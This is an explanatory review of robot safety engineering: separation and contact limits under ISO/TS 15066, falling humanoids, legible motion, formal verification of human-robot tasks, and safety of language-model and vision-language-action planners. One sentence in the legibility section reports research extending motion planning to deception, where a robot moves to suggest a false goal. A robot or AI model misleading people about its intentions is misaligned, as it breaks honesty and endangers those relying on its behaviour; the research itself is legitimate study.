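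Leahy and colleagues distinguish between a machine that has left its operating envelope and one whose model of that envelope is wrong. For example, a monitor can report a wet floor if the designers specified a dry one and fitted a moisture sensor. But if nobody thought of brake wear, the robot may be unsafe even when every specified condition holds. Leahy and colleagues argue that neither runtime monitors nor existing methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs were designed to identify such errors in the model.

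A shield's formal guarantee also applies only while the surroundings behave as the model allows. Alshiekh and colleagues treat the machine and its surroundings as opponents in a game, and count the machine as the winner if the surroundings do something the model rules out. If a faulty valve lets 3 litres per second into the water tank, which the model rules out, the tank can overflow without violating the shield's guarantee.

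But a level that rises by 3 litres in one second also proves that the model is wrong, and a designer can set an alarm for it. The same approach works for brakes. A hospital robot brakes many times a day for ordinary reasons, so a monitor can compare each stop with the expected deceleration and report wear long before an emergency. The monitor would not help with a single wet patch, which the robot may discover only when it brakes there.

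No comparison of this kind helps if the monitor receives the same wrong information as the controller. If both rely on one camera system that fails to detect a patient on the floor, neither will react. A second copy of the software would probably make the same mistake. *GURU* (2026) notes that in nuclear plants, the main concern about several systems failing at once is a fault shared by identical copies of a program, and that the established defence is to use different designs. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) applies this idea to perception by combining a learned system with a separate safety system. For the hospital robot, a laser scanner that checks for any solid object near the floor might detect a patient the camera software does not recognise as a person.

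Designers can also allow for errors they have not identified. If they assume from the start that the robot needs 3 metres to stop, it will be safe with worn brakes, but in a crowded corridor it will brake constantly. Driving more slowly is often better, because stopping distance grows with the square of speed. At 1 metre per second, the robot stops in 75 centimetres even with worn brakes.

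## Physical safety when robots and people share space

Industrial robotics first protected people by keeping them away from the machines. A fence keeps workers beyond the arm's reach even if the planner, the domain model and the cameras are all wrong. *Virtual Adversarial Humans finding Hazards in Robot Workplaces* (2021) describes the standards behind this approach. ISO 13857 governs the size and position of fences, so that nobody can reach over or around them. ISO 13855 covers devices that detect people without touching them, such as laser scanners and light curtains, which stop the machine when someone breaks a beam.

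But a fence also keeps a person and a robot from working on the same part, and a hospital can't fence off its corridors. In 2016 the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published ISO/TS 15066, a specification for industrial robots that share space with workers. *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066* (2023) lists the four ways of working together that the specification allows. The robot can stand still while a person is in its space, or a person can guide it by hand. The other two matter most for planners, because in both the robot keeps moving on its own. Under speed and separation monitoring, the robot must always be able to stop before it touches anyone. Under power and force limiting, it may touch people as long as the contact stays within set limits on force and pressure.

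### Stopping before contact

Speed and separation monitoring sets a minimum distance like the one that the monitor in the simulated warehouse checked. *Safe physical HRI* (2019) sets out the formula from ISO/TS 15066:

*S* = *S*ₕ + *S*ᵣ + *S*ₛ + *C* + *Z*

Suppose a robot arm moves at 0.5 metres per second, reacts in 0.1 seconds and needs another 0.3 seconds to stop. A person walks towards it at 1.6 metres per second, the speed engineers assume when no sensor measures it.

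| Term | What it covers | Metres |
|---|---|---|
| *S*ₕ | The person's walk while the robot reacts and stops: 1.6 × (0.1 + 0.3) | 0.64 |
| *S*ᵣ | The robot's movement before it starts to brake: 0.5 × 0.1 | 0.05 |
| *S*ₛ | The robot's movement while it brakes | 0.08 |
| *C* | How far a hand or arm can reach into the sensor's field before the sensor detects it | 0.10 |
| *Z* | Errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot | 0.07 |
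| *S* | Minimum distance | 0.94 |

ISO has since moved most of the specification's requirements into its main standard for robot installations, *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025), which has a mandatory annex on the separation distance.

About two thirds of the 94 centimetres comes from the person's walking. Slowing the robot helps mainly because it stops sooner, which gives the person less time to approach. At half the speed, with the same brakes, the arm stops in 0.15 seconds and the distance falls to about 62 centimetres. If the camera system takes an extra 0.1 seconds to recognise a person, the distance grows by 21 centimetres.

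The calculated distance is only as accurate as its inputs. *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* (2021) calculates a distance of 0.236 metres for a much faster arm, moving at 5 metres per second. That figure leaves out the reach allowance and the error in the person's position, because both depend on the sensor. It also assumes that the arm stops within 0.1 seconds and 5 centimetres, but an arm that brakes evenly from 5 metres per second to a stop in 0.1 seconds travels 25 centimetres.

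A person can also move faster than the formula assumes. Someone running at 4 metres per second covers 1.6 metres in the 0.4 seconds the first arm needs to stop, so they could reach it while it is still moving. Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026), in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, ask how a stationary robot could remain "safe" if someone runs into it. Speed and separation monitoring doesn't cover that collision because it only requires the robot to have stopped.

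In a crowded room, a robot that follows only this rule would spend much of its time standing still.

### Limiting the harm of contact

ISO/TS 15066 limits how hard a robot may touch a person, and these limits come largely from measurements of pain. Zanella and colleagues describe how researchers at the University of Mainz tested 29 places on the bodies of 100 healthy adults and recorded the force and pressure at which each person began to feel pain. Tissue tolerates a brief load better than a long one, so the specification doubles most of the limits for contacts shorter than half a second, but not those for the face and skull.

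A planner needs a limit on speed, not force. To convert one into the other, the specification treats a collision as two masses with a spring between them. The robot's effective mass, *m*ᵣ, is the part of its mass that contributes to the blow, and *m*ₕ is the same for the part of the body it hits. The spring represents soft tissue with stiffness *k*. If the robot arrives at speed *v*, the energy stored in the tissue at the moment of greatest compression is

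½ · μ · *v*², where μ = *m*ᵣ · *m*ₕ / (*m*ᵣ + *m*ₕ)

A spring under force *F* stores *F*²/2*k*. Setting the two equal gives the highest permitted speed:

*v*ₘₐₓ = *F*ₘₐₓ / √(μ · *k*)

Suppose a robot with an effective mass of 4 kilograms hits someone's forearm, which the specification treats as a 2-kilogram mass. The reduced mass μ is then 1.33 kilograms. If the stiffness is 40,000 newtons per metre and the force limit is 160 newtons for slow contact, which doubles to 320 newtons for a brief blow, the robot may move at up to 1.39 metres per second.

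A forearm resting against a wall cannot recoil, so μ rises to the robot's full 4 kilograms. The robot may also keep pressing on the arm, so the force limit is 160 newtons, and the permitted speed drops to 0.40 metres per second. A planner therefore has to account for the walls and tables around a person as well as the person.

The shape of the robot matters too. Where the limit is a pressure, doubling the area of contact doubles the permitted force and therefore the permitted speed. A sharp tool reduces the contact area, so an arm that is harmless with a sponge may be dangerous with a scalpel. This is one reason to judge the whole task and not just the arm. ISO dropped the term "collaborative robot" from its 2025 standard, reasoning that only an application can be collaborative.

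### What the pain tests leave out

The Mainz tests used slow, steady pressure, while a collision begins with an impact. The specification accounts for this difference with its factor of two, but researchers have since measured pain from impacts directly. Zanella and colleagues recommend these newer results because they are closer to real collisions and include variation between people.

All the volunteers were healthy adults. This roughly fits the 2025 standard, which applies to workplaces where the people near the robots are working adults and the public is excluded or has restricted access, but it doesn't fit a hospital. A pain limit is cautious for most people because pain normally begins before injury, but it may not be cautious for a patient with brittle bones or very thin skin.

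Contact that does not hurt at first can still cause harm. A force of 160 newtons, about the weight of 16 kilograms, could push a frail patient off balance, and the fall could injure them. Someone who carries tables with a robot all day might also strain a shoulder, even if no single push exceeds a limit. Zanella and colleagues note that existing standards do not address such injuries from prolonged contact.

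They also object that the specification has no separate model for a body part that cannot recoil. It lowers the permitted force for slow contact but still models the person as free to move away. They calculated that this allows higher speeds than a model of a trapped person would, with the largest differences for the neck, hands and arms.

Engineers can also disagree about how to classify a contact. In *ISO/TS 15066: How Different Interpretations Affect Risk Assessment*, Kirschner and colleagues (2022) compared several readings of the specification's definitions and tested on four commercial robots whether each kept the contact forces within the limits. Zanella and colleagues cite this work as evidence that ambiguous wording can lead engineers to underestimate a hazard.

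### Both rules as speed limits in a planner

*Safety-aware time-optimal motion planning with uncertain human state estimation* (2022) and *Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* (2025) both treat the two rules as limits on speed. For contact, the limit is the formula above. For separation, the planner takes the current distance *S* and works out how fast the robot may go. If the robot brakes at a constant rate *a* after a reaction time *T*, and *C* now includes the sensing errors, the answer is

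*v*ₘₐₓ = √(*v*ₕ² + (*aT*)² + 2*a*(*S* − *C*)) − *aT* − *v*ₕ

where *v*ₕ is the person's speed. The table uses the arm from the first example and the limit for a trapped forearm from the second. All speeds are in metres per second:

| Distance to the person | Limit from separation | Limit from contact | Higher of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.00 m | 1.18 | 0.40 | 1.18 |
| 1.50 m | 0.88 | 0.40 | 0.88 |
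| 0.94 m | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| 0.60 m | 0.24 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 0.30 m | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

*A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024) points out that a robot that follows only the contact rule is slow even when nobody is near. Some researchers therefore switch, according to distance, between this rule, which requires any contact to be mild enough, and one that requires the robot to be able to stop before contact. The robot needs to satisfy only one of the rules, so it may use the higher of their speed limits.

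These limits can change which path is best. Suppose one path is 2 metres long and passes 60 centimetres from a worker, and another is 3 metres long and stays 1.5 metres away. The separation rule restricts only the robot's speed towards the person, but a cautious planner can apply it to the robot's overall speed. The short path then takes 5 seconds and the long one 3.4, so a planner that minimises time will go round the worker even if nobody has written a rule about keeping clear of people.

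The planner has to predict where the worker will be, and its prediction may be wrong, so a runtime monitor still has to check the real distance and slow the robot if necessary.

### How much speed the limits cost

In a numerical experiment without human participants, Zanella and colleagues calculated permitted speeds for a Panda, a light research arm, with no tool or load. They placed the arm's end at points 5 centimetres apart throughout its workspace, computed the arm's effective mass in 20 directions at each point, and averaged the permitted speeds for each part of the human body.

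They then took away information. First they assumed that the person might be trapped, and replaced the computed mass with the specification's simple estimate, which is half the robot's moving mass plus its load. Next they assumed that the robot could not tell which part of the body it might hit, so it had to treat every contact as a blow to the face. The resulting limits, in metres per second, include:

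| Part of the body | Robot has full information | Person may be trapped, simple mass estimate | Part of the body also unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face | 0.22 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Chest | 1.55 | 0.42 | 0.10 |
| Hands and fingers | 2.21 | 0.31 | 0.10 |

A robot without this information must move about 15 times slower near a person's chest than a robot that has it. The slowdown in a real job would be smaller, because a robot also spends time gripping, accelerating and waiting.

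Better perception could recover much of the lost speed, but people's safety would then depend on that perception. The average speed limit for contact with the neck is 1.62 metres per second, more than seven times the limit for the face. If the robot misjudges the height of someone's head by a few centimetres, or the person bends down, it could hit their face at a speed allowed only for the neck. Zanella and colleagues report that most factories don't use such perception systems, partly because the technology isn't reliable enough and partly because small firms prefer something simpler.

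### The rules in late 2026

According to Zanella and colleagues, ISO copied the contact limits unchanged from ISO/TS 15066, *Robots and robotic devices — Collaborative robots* (2016), into the 2025 standard. They appear there in an informative annex, which offers guidance, whereas the annex on separation distance is binding on anyone who claims to follow the standard. ISO/TS 15066 remains current, but ISO plans to revise it.

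Neither document was written for robots that have to balance. ISO is working on a separate standard, *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, which covers machines on legs or balancing wheels. It is still a committee draft, and it too applies only to workplaces that bar or restrict public access. A second part, on installing such robots, will follow. Other standards, such as ISO 13482 for service robots, cover homes and hospitals.

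The EU's Machinery Regulation will replace the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027, whether or not these documents are ready. Le Fil Robotique's *Robots humanoïdes* (2026), an AI-written summary of a trade magazine's guide, reports that the guide examined five ISO texts relevant to humanoid and legged robots and found none of them published. One of them, a new edition of ISO 13482, was in the final stage of approval. Without an agreed standard, manufacturers can try to show in other ways that a humanoid meets the law, but they have to make more of the case themselves. The same humanoid can also fall under different standards depending on whether the buyer plans to use it in a factory or in a service job.

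China is drafting rules specifically for humanoids. In August 2026 its industry ministry, MIIT, proposed formulating at least 100 key standards by 2028, according to Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026). On 2 December the ministry published *关于公开征求《人形机器人 电气安全要求》等9项强制性国家标准制修订计划项目意见的公示* (2026), which invites comments until 9 December on plans for nine mandatory national standards, including ones on the electrical safety, mechanical safety and ethical design of humanoids. The ethics standard would require a robot to get the user's active consent before intimate physical contact, according to Xinhua's *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求* (2026). These are still plans to write standards, so nobody can yet test a robot against them.

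*Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and likewise found that standards lag behind the technology. Most of the studies concerned physical safety, and fewer dealt with standards or security.

### When cutting the power makes a robot fall

The last resort for stopping an ordinary robot arm is to cut its power, which makes brakes lock the joints and hold the arm in place. A humanoid robot has to keep adjusting its legs to stay upright, so cutting its power may make it fall on the person the emergency stop was meant to protect.

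If a humanoid 1.75 metres tall topples like a rigid pole, its head is moving at 2.6 metres per second by the time it has tilted 30 degrees, and at 7.2 metres per second when it hits the floor. Even 2.6 metres per second is well above the 1.55 that the Panda may use near someone's chest, and the humanoid is much heavier than a Panda.

A fall also increases the minimum separation distance. The robot is not safe until it has finished falling, so its stopping distance is up to 1.75 metres instead of 8 centimetres. If the fall takes one second, a person can walk 1.76 metres while the robot reacts and falls. With the other terms as before, the minimum distance is 3.7 metres, about four times the arm's.

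A robot can avoid the fall by getting down before it switches off. *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Agility Robotics unveiled a humanoid it designed to work safely close to people. *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026) describes the robot dropping to its knees when a person comes round a corner. This applies the fallback principle from the previous section, because a kneeling robot has a shorter distance to fall.

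Kneeling takes time, however, and it needs power and a working balance controller. If it takes two seconds, a person can walk 3.4 metres while the robot reacts and kneels. At a blind corner, the robot may first detect someone at half that distance. It might then do better to stand still and keep its balance, since a person can walk round a standing robot more easily than avoid one dropping to the floor.

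The right response also depends on why someone pressed the button. If the robot is about to knock over a shelf, it can kneel before switching off, but if someone's hand is caught in its knee joint, kneeling would crush the hand. The button could cut power to the arms at once while the legs hold their position, but that would not free a hand caught in a leg.

None of these responses works if the balance controller has failed. The robot will fall, and people are safe only if they are far enough away. A factory can mark out 3.7 metres of floor around a humanoid and keep people off it, but this separates people from the robot just as a fence would. A hospital ward or a kitchen doesn't have that much space, so a robot there should probably have a wide, heavy base that stays upright without power.

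## People's expectations, roles and authority as part of safety

A hospital robot can stay within every limit on distance and force and still hurt someone. Suppose it comes round a corner, stops well short of a patient with a walking frame, then starts moving again without warning. She steps back, trips and breaks her hip, although the robot never touched her.

Human-robot interaction (HRI) is the study of how people and robots work together, communicate and affect each other. HRI researchers treat the person and the robot as one system, so safety depends on what the person expects the robot to do as well as on the robot's brakes.

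### Asimov's laws as design rules

Weld and Etzioni named their 1994 call to action after Asimov's First Law. Asimov's other two laws require a robot to obey people and to protect itself, unless doing so conflicts with a higher law. In 2009 Robin Murphy, who works on rescue robots, and David Woods, who studies how people work with automation, argued against using these laws as design rules.

One practical objection was that, to obey the First Law, a robot would have to recognise people without fail, work out their intentions, and detect when its model of the world is wrong. In a post about the argument, CRASAR's *Beyond Asimov; The Three Laws of Responsible Robotics* (2009), Murphy recalls a researcher who told the press that a robot met the First Law because it avoided people. The robot actually avoided heat sources, and it avoided people because they are warm. Such a robot would also avoid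 a radiator, and might fail to detect someone in thick protective clothing.

Murphy and Woods also objected that computers could not follow ordinary speech well enough to take orders. That point has aged badly, since language models now do this well. Their main objection doesn't depend on technology. Asimov's laws make the robot responsible for safety, but legally a robot is a product. After an accident, people look for whoever built it, gave it the wrong instructions or failed to stop it. Murphy and Woods therefore wrote replacements that begin with the people who deploy robots:

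| Asimov's law | Murphy and Woods's replacement | What it might mean in a hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Do not harm people | People may deploy a robot only if it and those working with it together meet the highest legal and professional standards | Someone checks the routes, trains the porters and fits a recorder for accident investigations |
| Obey people | The robot responds to people in a way that suits their roles | A fire officer can order it out of a doorway, but a visitor cannot send it to the drug store |
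| Protect yourself | The robot can protect itself, as long as it hands over control smoothly | It calls a porter while it still has enough charge to wait safely |

Under the role rule, whether a robot should let someone override its refusal depends on who is asking. The person doesn't always have final authority. Murphy and Woods give the example of aircraft software that prevents a pilot from overriding certain commands when there is too little time to react.

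Smooth handovers need planning. If a nurse takes 30 seconds to put down a tray, reach the robot and understand the problem, the robot has to stay safe by itself for that long, so it must call her before it runs out of safe options. Murphy and Woods complained that many robots lacked even a routine for returning home when they lost radio contact. Seventeen years later, *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* describes a French Army challenge in which people in a vehicle work with robots in the field. It leaves open how to guarantee that a robot will retreat when it loses contact, or stop and warn its operator when it can't get through.

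### Duties or constraints?

Planning researchers can reasonably reply to Murphy and Woods that a planner can compute whether deleting a file would break a dont-disturb constraint, but cannot compute whether an action is "appropriate" or meets the highest professional standards. Much of the criticism of Asimov also does not apply to Weld and Etzioni's agent, which needs only the specific conditions that a person has written down. An outsider can also check in advance whether a robot would break a precise rule, whereas courts usually examine a deployer's duties only after someone is hurt.

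The best argument for starting with duties is that somebody has to choose the constraint. The heat-avoiding robot may have followed the rule "never drive into a heat source" perfectly. The mistake was to think that this rule protected people, and checking plans against the rule would never have revealed that mistake. Duties also cover hazards that nobody has listed. Murphy and Woods point out that designers can be sure some disturbances will occur, even if they may not foresee a particular one. If staff start leaving trolleys in a side passage, the robot's constraints stay the same, but a safety officer has to deal with the trolleys.

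A hospital needs both a safety officer and a robot with a sophisticated planner, and choosing good constraints for the robot is one of its duties as the deployer. If it can't afford both, it should probably keep the safety officer and buy a simpler robot, because a sophisticated planner can't detect when its rules no longer fit the building.

### Predictable and legible motion

The patient with the walking frame needed to know what the robot would do next. *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) separates two properties that people often treat as one. Motion is *predictable* if it matches what an observer who knows the robot's goal would expect. It is *legible* if an observer who doesn't know the goal can infer it quickly and confidently.

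Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, give formulas for predictability and legibility. They assume that people expect a robot to move efficiently, and measure efficiency by a cost, such as path length. The most predictable path to a known goal has the lowest cost, and the predictability score of any path is e^(−cost).

For legibility, the observer compares the possible goals. The detour for a goal is the cost of the path so far, plus the lowest cost of reaching that goal from here, minus the lowest cost of going there directly from the start. The probability of each goal is then proportional to

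(how likely the goal seemed beforehand) × e^(−detour)

The legibility score is the average probability of the robot's true goal over the whole movement, with early moments counting more.

Suppose a hospital robot is heading for the right-hand one of two doors. Each is 10 metres away, they are 4 metres apart, and both seem equally likely at first. The cost is the distance in metres. After 3 metres, an observer would judge the two paths below as follows:

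| Path | Detour if the goal is the right door | Detour if the goal is the left door | Probability of the right door |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to the right door | 0 m | 0.34 m | 58% |
| Swinging out to the right first | 0.22 m | 1.01 m | 69% |

The swing makes the robot's goal clearer, but the path is 22 centimetres longer, so its predictability score is about 20% lower.

Dragan and Srinivasa tested the distinction with 432 people recruited online. Participants watched videos of a dot, a two-armed robot called HERB or a human reaching for one of two objects close together. Some stopped the video as soon as they thought they knew the goal. A wrong answer scored zero, and a right answer scored more the earlier it was given. The legible movements averaged 6.75 and the predictable ones 5.73, while random guessing would have given 2.5. Other participants knew the goal and rated, on a seven-point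 scale, how well the movement matched what they had expected. They rated the predictable movements 0.8 points higher than the legible ones.

Both effects were small, and the ratings for HERB did not fit the theory. People found its predictable movement no more expected than its legible one. When the researchers asked five more people how HERB would reach for the object, they got five different answers. One thought its hand was too big to avoid the other object, and another thought it could move only one joint at a time. A planner can't match everyone's expectations with a single cost function if people disagree this much about what the robot can do.

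In a further experiment with the dot, exaggerating its path more made the goal clearer up to a point, then stopped helping. People who saw the first half of the most exaggerated path were more inclined to believe that the dot was heading for neither object. Dragan and Srinivasa therefore limit how far a legible path may depart from the expected one.

These experiments measured people's guesses about videos and did not measure accidents. In *Legible Robot Motion Planning*, Dragan (2015) later tested legible motion in a physical task that people and a robot did together, and the results suggested that it improved performance, trust and comfort. But legible motion can also create hazards. In one of Dragan and Srinivasa's examples, the robot makes its goal clearer by passing closer to an obstacle than people would expect, and in a ward that obstacle could be someone's bed. Dragan also extended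 the mathematics to deception, since a robot that can calculate which movement reveals its goal can also calculate which one suggests a false goal.

### Feeling safe and being safe

Perceived safety is a person's own judgement of how safe they are around a robot. Researchers usually measure it with questionnaires filled in afterwards. *Human Stress Response and Perceived Safety during Encounters with Quadruped Robots* (2024) instead looks for signs of stress in heart and skin signals, because it studies brief encounters in which a person and a robot share a space without working together, and sensors can follow these from moment to moment. However, a person's heart may be racing for reasons unrelated to the robot, such as having just climbed the stairs.

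Pandey, Parasuraman and Doshi (2025), in *Integrating Perceptions*, combined questionnaires with measurements of distance and speed. In a simulated rescue, a robot drove along an 11-metre route. Of the 61 participants, 31 played casualties and rode on it, while 30 stood by the route. Each took part in six runs: two at 0.3 metres per second, two at 0.75, and two at 0.5 in which a hidden operator steered. The researchers fitted this score to the answers:

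safety score = ((distance − stopping distance − 0.46) / (3.7 − 0.46))^ρ

Distances are in metres, and scores are capped at 0 and 1. The number ρ is higher for more nervous people. If the robot is 2 metres away and needs 0.1 metres to stop, the score is 0.44 for someone with a ρ of 1, 0.20 for a more nervous person with a ρ of 2, and 0.67 for a relaxed person with a ρ of 0.5. Whatever ρ is, the score falls to zero when the robot is 46 centimetres plus its stopping distance away. A robot that uses the score can therefore keep further away from nervous people without coming closer than this minimum to relaxed people.

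In a study by Pandey and colleagues, people felt safer when the robot behaved consistently and when they were in a positive mood, and their answers fell into a few distinct types. Those who rode on the robot felt less safe on repeated runs, although the researchers had expected everyone to feel safer with practice. The robot drove at the same speed in both runs of each kind, so the physical risk had presumably hardly changed. The participants were mostly students, with an average age of 20, so the fitted values may not suit an elderly patient.

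Overestimating a robot's safety is more dangerous than underestimating it. *Formalizing and Guaranteeing Human-Robot Interaction* (Kress-Gazit, Eder and colleagues, 2020) observes that people become less careful with machines they know well. A hospital porter who has passed a robot five hundred times may cut in front of it with half a metre to spare, feeling safer than on the first day but in more danger. If the hospital relied on staff surveys, it would mistake the porter's confidence for an improvement in safety.

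### Putting the person into a proof

Most formal verification in robotics has dealt with the robot's internal workings, according to *Statistical Model Checking of Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios* (2020). Verifying how a robot interacts with a person also requires stated assumptions about what that person might do. As with the proofs discussed earlier, the result holds only under the stated assumptions. Kress-Gazit and colleagues call this assume-guarantee reasoning. Good assumptions about people are hard to choose because no model describes a typical human, and the same person may be slower in the evening than in the morning.

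In *Toward Reliable Autonomous Robotic Assistants Through Formal Verification*, Webster, Dixon and colleagues (2015) checked the behaviour of Care-O-bot, a home assistant in a test house at the University of Hertfordshire. The robot follows 31 rules about matters such as answering the door. The researchers translated the rules into a model that included a person, then used the SPIN model checker to test four properties. Two were that the robot eventually goes to the kitchen or the sofa when the person sends it there. Another was that it offers to watch television with someone who has been sitting in front of the set for an hour, and the fourth concerned medicine due at 5 p.m.

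In the original model, the person had six options each hour, including doing nothing. The researchers then used sensor records from someone who had lived in the house for four and a half days to make the person more realistic. All four properties held in every version, but the search grew. These are the figures for the first property:

| How the model represented the person | States searched | Seconds |
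|---|---|---|
| Free choice of 6 options | 302,160 | 9.9 |
| Exact replay of 21 hours of the records | 114,501 | 8.4 |
| Free choice of 26 activities | 1,122,836 | 107 |
| Free choice of 133 combinations of activities | 4,470,619 | 872 |

The combinations were necessary because people do several things at once, such as sitting at the table, eating and taking medicine.

The proofs by Webster and colleagues assume that every sensor is accurate. The medicine property establishes only that the robot will register that the medicine is due, not that the person will hear a reminder or take the tablets. Dixon's *Towards Verification of Domestic Robot Assistants* lists a missed medicine reminder among the legal and ethical issues that such robots raise. The 2026 workshop report still lists the variety of people with a stake in a home, and the way homes change, as open problems for this work.

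### A table leg changes hands

The table-leg project mentioned earlier compared a proof with what real people did. *A Corroborative Approach to Verification and Validation of Human–Robot Teams* (Webster, Western and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot, BERT 2, that helps a person assemble a table. It picks up a table leg, holds it out and waits for the person to say they are ready. It then checks whether the person is looking at the leg, has a hand on it and is pulling gently. If all three checks succeed, it lets go. The researchers wanted at least 95% of handovers to succeed in a factory, or 60% in a laboratory.

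Their first formal model gave a success rate of almost 100%. The modelled person never got distracted and always did the right thing, and the robot could repeat a failed sensor reading until its time ran out. In the first simulation, only 80 of 100 handovers succeeded, mostly because the robot dropped the leg, a failure the formal model did not include. Ten volunteers then tried ten handovers each, and 88 of the 100 succeeded. The robot lost its grip twice, failed to detect the person's pull seven times and lost track of the leg three times.

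The researchers put these failure rates into the formal model, along with a software crash that had occurred once in 500 later simulations. The chance of success is then the chance that nothing goes wrong:

0.980 × 0.929 × 0.969 × 0.998 ≈ 0.880

An adjusted simulation gave 87.8%. The close agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because the researchers had used the volunteers' results to set up both models. The comparison was more valuable for showing that the first proof had left out dropped legs and for revealing, through the simulation, a crash that the volunteers never encountered. A fault that occurs in 0.2% of runs has only an 18% chance of appearing in 100 trials.

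The success rate is also weak evidence about injuries. A more important safety requirement was that the robot must not release the leg if the person isn't ready, since it could land on their foot. The experiments never tested this, because the volunteers had practised, had instructions to complete the task, and were ready every time. In the formal model, the requirement held with probability 1, but the modelled person always looked and pulled correctly. The simulation passed all 53 relevant tests, but the program that judged them counted the person as ready whenever the robot's sensors reported it, so it could not detect a sensor error. All the evidence for this requirement therefore depends on an unchecked assumption about the person or the sensors.

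The recordings also showed that the robot started faster than its speed limit in 20 of 98 trials. This did not spoil the handovers, so a team that looked only at the success rate would have missed it. According to the workshop report, extending this combined method beyond narrowly defined tasks is an open problem.

### When the person breaks the assumption

Suppose a proof shows that the handover is safe if the person watches the leg. If the person looks away, the proof is still valid, but its assumption no longer holds, so it does not guarantee that the handover is safe. Designers can respond by assuming less about people, learning more about them, or asking them.

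A worst-case model lets the person do anything within stated bounds. The rule for separation distance does this by assuming a walking speed, and the Care-O-bot model lets the person choose freely from a list of actions. The designer doesn't have to guess what people are thinking, but the robot may become too cautious to be useful. Kress-Gazit and colleagues give the example of a car joining a highway. The safest course is to wait until no other vehicle is near, which is not reasonable on a busy road. A person can also still exceed the model's bounds, for instance by running.

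Designers can learn a model of people's behaviour from data, as Pandey and colleagues did when they fitted ρ. If people in the data nearly always stand aside, the robot can pass at normal speed. But data from ten trained volunteers are little help in predicting how a confused patient will behave at night. The model can also go out of date when the robot performs well, because people come to trust the robot and leave it less room.

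A robot can ask a person instead of guessing. Before Care-O-bot settles down to watch television, it offers its user a choice on a tablet. BERT 2 also asks, but it checks the person's gaze, hand and pull before letting go of an object. These checks are sensible because someone can say "ready" and then turn to talk to a colleague. Asking also doesn't work when the person can't answer, such as a patient who is asleep.

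Suppose a hospital robot meets 200 people a day. If it asks each of them to let it pass and waits five seconds for a reply, it loses about 17 minutes a day. If it relies on a learned model that is right 99% of the time, it loses no time but misjudges two people a day. Those two mistakes do no harm if a worst-case calculation shows that the robot can still stop for anyone who steps out. The designer should use the worst case to set the speed and distance, and let the learned model choose routes and times within those limits. The robot can ask only where a wrong guess matters and there is time for an answer, such as at the door of a patient's room.

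A runtime monitor can also check the assumption that a person is paying attention. Kress-Gazit and colleagues mention driver assistance systems that track a driver's eyes and suggest a break when the driver seems sleepy. They would like similar general-purpose monitors for robots, which could switch to a safe mode when a person stops paying attention. That safe mode can't hand control to the same person. If BERT 2 detects that its partner has looked away, it can keep hold of the leg, but a car with a sleeping driver must be able to pull over by itself.

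## Safety when the planner is a learned model

The robots in the earlier sections have parts that an engineer can read, such as a list of preconditions, a table of costs or a rule for when to brake. Two kinds of learned model can now replace the planner. Both learn what actions do from examples and store that knowledge in a form that nobody can inspect.

### Two replacements for the planner

A language model, a program trained to continue text, can write the plan. Someone types "take the medicine to the ward", the model outputs a list of steps, and ordinary software carries them out. Many language models also accept images, so they can work from a robot's camera. The model has probably learned from its training text that a robot can't drive through a closed door, but this rule isn't written as a precondition anywhere in the program. An engineer can't look up what the model has learned about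 doors, or search through every plan it might write.

A checker can still examine each finished plan if someone writes a domain model for the checker to use. It then rejects plans that violate constraints such as dont-disturb, which previously guided the search for a plan.

A robot foundation model doesn't write a plan at all. Li, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Safety*, describe the usual design. One part of the model converts camera images into numbers, a language model combines these with the instruction, and a final part outputs commands for the arm. Developers first train the model on images and text from the internet, then on recordings of robots doing tasks, often with a person steering. If *o*ₜ is everything the robot has observed up to step *t*, *a*ₜ is the action in the recording and *l* is the instruction, this second stage minimises

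−Σ log π(*a*ₜ | *o*ₜ, *l*)

where π(*a*ₜ | *o*ₜ, *l*) is the probability that the model assigns to the recorded action. The model improves its score by copying the recordings. Harm doesn't appear in the formula, so the model learns to avoid a danger only if the recordings contain that danger and show someone avoiding it.

The earlier notions of safety carry over unevenly:

| Notion of safety | Language model writes a plan | Robot foundation model outputs movements |
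|---|---|---|
| Forbidden changes and side effects | A checker can find them if someone supplies a domain model | There is no plan to check in advance |
| Limit on the probability of harm | Only testing can estimate the probability | Only testing can estimate the probability |
| Proof about the planner | The model is too large for existing tools | The model is too large for existing tools |
| Runtime monitors and trusted controllers | Still work | Still work |
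| Limits on speed and force | Still work | Still work |

The safeguards in the last two rows concern things that sensors can measure, whatever program is in control. They would keep a robot from hitting a child, but not from leaving a bottle of pills within the child's reach.

### Do better planners avoid more dangers?

In *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks*, Zhang, Qu and colleagues (2026) tested 23 language models on this question. In one example, a robot has to put down a knife while a child is nearby. Putting it on the table or in a drawer achieves the goal, but only the drawer keeps it away from the child.

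The DESPITE benchmark has 12,279 planning tasks. A language model drafted them from household chores, social norms and hospital injury records, and human reviewers rejected about a third of the drafts that had passed automatic checks. Each task is a PDDL problem with facts such as "a child is near the table". The input to the model under test doesn't identify the dangerous actions. A validator runs the model's plan and adds to a danger counter whenever an action meets a hidden condition. A plan is safe if it reaches the goal with the counter still at zero.

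The researchers also scored danger avoidance separately from planning skill. For this score, the validator makes every precondition true before each action, so a plan that wouldn't work can still show whether the model steered clear of the danger. These are some results on the 1,044 hardest tasks:

| Model | Plans that reach the goal | Plans that avoid the danger, workable or not |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters | 0.5% | 41.4% |
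| Llama 3.1, 405 billion parameters | 52.5% | 52.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 with extended reasoning | 99.3% | 56.7% |
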